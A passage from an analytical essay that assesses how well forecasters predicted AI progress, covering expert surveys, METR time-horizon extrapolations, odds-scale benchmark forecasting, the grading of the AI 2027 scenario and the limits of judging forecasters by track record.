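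Expertise did not help much either. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025 on a broader question, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. All three groups put the probability at about 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

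Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so one outcome cannot prove that a 10% forecast was wrong. It is still evidence about who understood the subject better, because anyone who had said 50% would have given the actual outcome five times as much probability.

Todd had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. He was right to separate the two, because a high score on the first is weak evidence about the second. But weak evidence that an ability carries over doesn't show that it won't, and Todd's forecast amounted to a 93% chance that AI would fail for over two more years. People who demand strong evidence for rapid progress can easily make the same mistake of correctly seeing that a claim lacks support, then being too confident that it is false.

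### Little change, and change that came late

Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. In March 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Someone who expected fast progress on tests and slow change in the economy would have done well on both.

Expecting little change also worked well in an earlier and broader tournament, held in 2022, on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, and that both beat an educated sample of the public by a wide margin. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend.

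This supports Alexander's view that a trend should be the default, but the Forecasting Research Institute cautions that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. The first rule fails badly on a fast-moving benchmark. A forecast that applied it to FrontierMath at the end of 2025 would have been 54 percentage points too low by September.

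Company leaders' forecasts look much better or worse depending on the scoring rule. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions and counts as wrong any that miss their deadline. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 predictions. The only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

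Todd instead allows for delay, and thinks anyone who assumed that what leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". This rule is useful for judging whether a change is coming at all. But Todd chose the range after seeing the outcomes, and it is generous, since a forecast still counts as right if the change takes three times as long. In the same proportion, a two-year forecast would mean two to six years.

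Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, restates it precisely enough to be proved false, and judges it unlikely to come true. The author wishes Anthropic had also made intermediate predictions, so that outsiders could check whether the forecast was on track before the deadline.

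### Two errors behind forecasts that were too low

Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. The first is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or revert to the old one, so he often forecast something halfway between, but the faster trend lasted.

Ajeya Cotra of METR made a similar choice on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured 50% time horizon was about five hours. She forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and she added a little because recent growth might be faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. She reviewed the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which also appeared on Planned Obsolescence as *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

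The next table extrapolates the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from its release in late November 2025 to the end of 2026. The last two doubling times come from METR's revision, published two weeks after her forecast.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months, the long-run rate | 18 hours |
| 131 days, for models since 2023 | 42 hours |
| 89 days, for models since 2024 | About 110 hours |

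Her median was therefore close to the slow end, and even the middle rate would have put the horizon just above her 80th percentile. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her end-of-year guess to over 100 hours.

The January forecast had not yet failed. If the horizon grew from 12 hours at the long-run rate, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, within her original range. To exceed 100 hours by then, it would have to double about every three and a half months. METR's original tasks can't be used to check which happens, because they don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

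The midpoint between two trends is a sensible hedge for a forecaster who can give only one number, but it may be a value that neither trend would produce. A forecaster who thinks the two trends are equally likely should give a range that includes both. If a forecaster uses the midpoint on every question and the faster trend holds, all the forecasts will be too low.

Todd's second error was to read benchmark scores on a straight scale. Going from 10% to 12% looks like the same improvement as going from 2% to 4%, since both add two percentage points. The odds of success show the difference:

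odds = share of tasks solved ÷ share not solved

| Change in score | Change in odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.020 to 0.042 | 2.0 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.11 to 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.11 to 0.25 | 2.3 |
| 80% to 90% | 4 to 9 | 2.3 |

In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor. If capability rises steadily, the score therefore rises slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near 100%. A forecaster who sees the score go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time will underestimate it for years.

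FrontierMath shows how much the choice of scale can affect an extrapolation. The best score was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened, 24% three weeks later, after o3, and about 40% at the end of 2025. The table extrapolates these figures nine months, to September 2026, when the actual score was 94%.

| Starting point | Forecast on a straight scale | Forecast on the odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, November 2024 | 66% | 88% |
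| 24%, December 2024 | 52% | 54% |

Changing to the odds scale removes most of the error with the earlier start but almost none with the later one, because the odds had only doubled during 2025. Someone who used the odds scale but began counting after o3 would still have been 40 points too low. The odds scale corrects a mistake, but forecasters still have to judge which stretch of the past to extend and whether the remaining problems are unusually hard.

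### How closely events have followed AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, contains many dated predictions, which the group graded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). A score of 100% means that a quantity moved as fast as in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

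Overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, averaged across categories of prediction. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and it did not want that subject to dominate.

This is a fair reason, but the choice affects the forecast. In the scenario, AI starts to take over AI research at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 months by the pace gives a new date. Category averages ranged from 58% to 66%, and the lowest gives April 2028. The median of 84%, drawn from the same evidence, gives May 2027.

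The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace in a mistaken graph that the writers had shared. A reader could therefore judge the same measurements to be on schedule or well behind, depending on which forecast they used.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, found reality about one month behind the scenario in September 2025. The predictions were for August, five months after publication. If five months of predicted progress took six, the pace was 83% of the scenario's, which is closer to 65% than a one-month lag suggests. The check also noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

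In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) raised the estimated pace from 65% to between 70% and 90%. Todd cites this range when he calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. But the AI Futures Project had also changed its method by removing old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slowest. Removing expired predictions is reasonable, but the rise therefore does not show that events were catching up with the scenario.

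The predictions about people and governments fared worse. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention to AI, though the writers now doubt that the survey they chose was a good measure of it. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but this had not happened. It also predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February the AI Futures Project put the lead at no more than two months.

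AI's contribution to the speed of AI research also scored badly, which caused an argument on the blog Second Thoughts. One of the graders explained in the comments that the score was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. This made progress look far behind the forecast even where growth since then had been respectable.

Three months after the August grading, this measure had gone from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, based on METR's estimates for Anthropic that the pace had doubled and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

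They now all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, the scenario's year, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their dates had moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), partly because they now expected time horizons to double faster. Daniel Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one. That change of judgement alone makes his forecast about six months earlier if time horizons double every four months.

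METR's heavily redacted report was the largest single reason for the November forecast. The figure of 1.7 is also sensitive to AI's share of the acceleration. It is close to 2^0.8, where 0.8 is that share. With a share of one half, which is more than Tadepalli allows, the same calculation gives 1.4.

The episode counts against this particular causal model, whatever the true share turns out to be. Its builders designed it to show how AI speeds up research, but if METR is right, it almost ruled out what happened. They have looked for the fault but have not yet reached a firm conclusion. Simply extending the recent trend would not have predicted the acceleration either.

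### The limits of a track record

Nearly all the questions in these reviews have a numerical answer, because otherwise nobody could score them. AI improves fastest where success is easy to check, so a good record on such questions is weak evidence about other work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster describes expecting time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, horizons seem to be a half or a third of METR's. A single time-horizon forecast could therefore be much too low for one kind of work and too high for another.

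Todd and the AI Futures Project also assessed their own forecasts. Both reported their failures, and Todd says that two of his five formal forecasts missed. But a reviewer decides which old statements count as forecasts, and Todd's finding that progress beat expectations also helps defend his March 2025 article, which critics had accused of repeating company hype. Formal surveys like LEAP, by contrast, record the questions and answers before anyone knows the outcome.

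The people reporting a survey can misread it. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record a correction to a result about scenarios for AI progress. The question asked panellists to predict how others would later judge events, but the first version of the report presented the answers as forecasts of the events themselves. The blogger titotal published an account of the error, and the institute revised its report.

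The outcomes are also related to one another. The same few models set the records on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon, and they earn much of the revenue. A forecaster who was right about those models will look right several times over. If the errors in *n* forecasts all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is only as informative as a smaller number of independent forecasts:

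effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

If forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, five of them provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones, and 20 provide about as much as 1.9. More questions about the same 18 months therefore add little. Forecasts over several separate periods would be more informative, especially if progress slowed in one of them, because someone who always predicts rapid progress will score well whenever progress is rapid.

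A forecast can also reach the right date through faulty reasoning. If AI takes over research in 2027, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) will have given the right year. But Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug that had made their model's date earlier, so in that case fixing the bug would have made the forecast less accurate.
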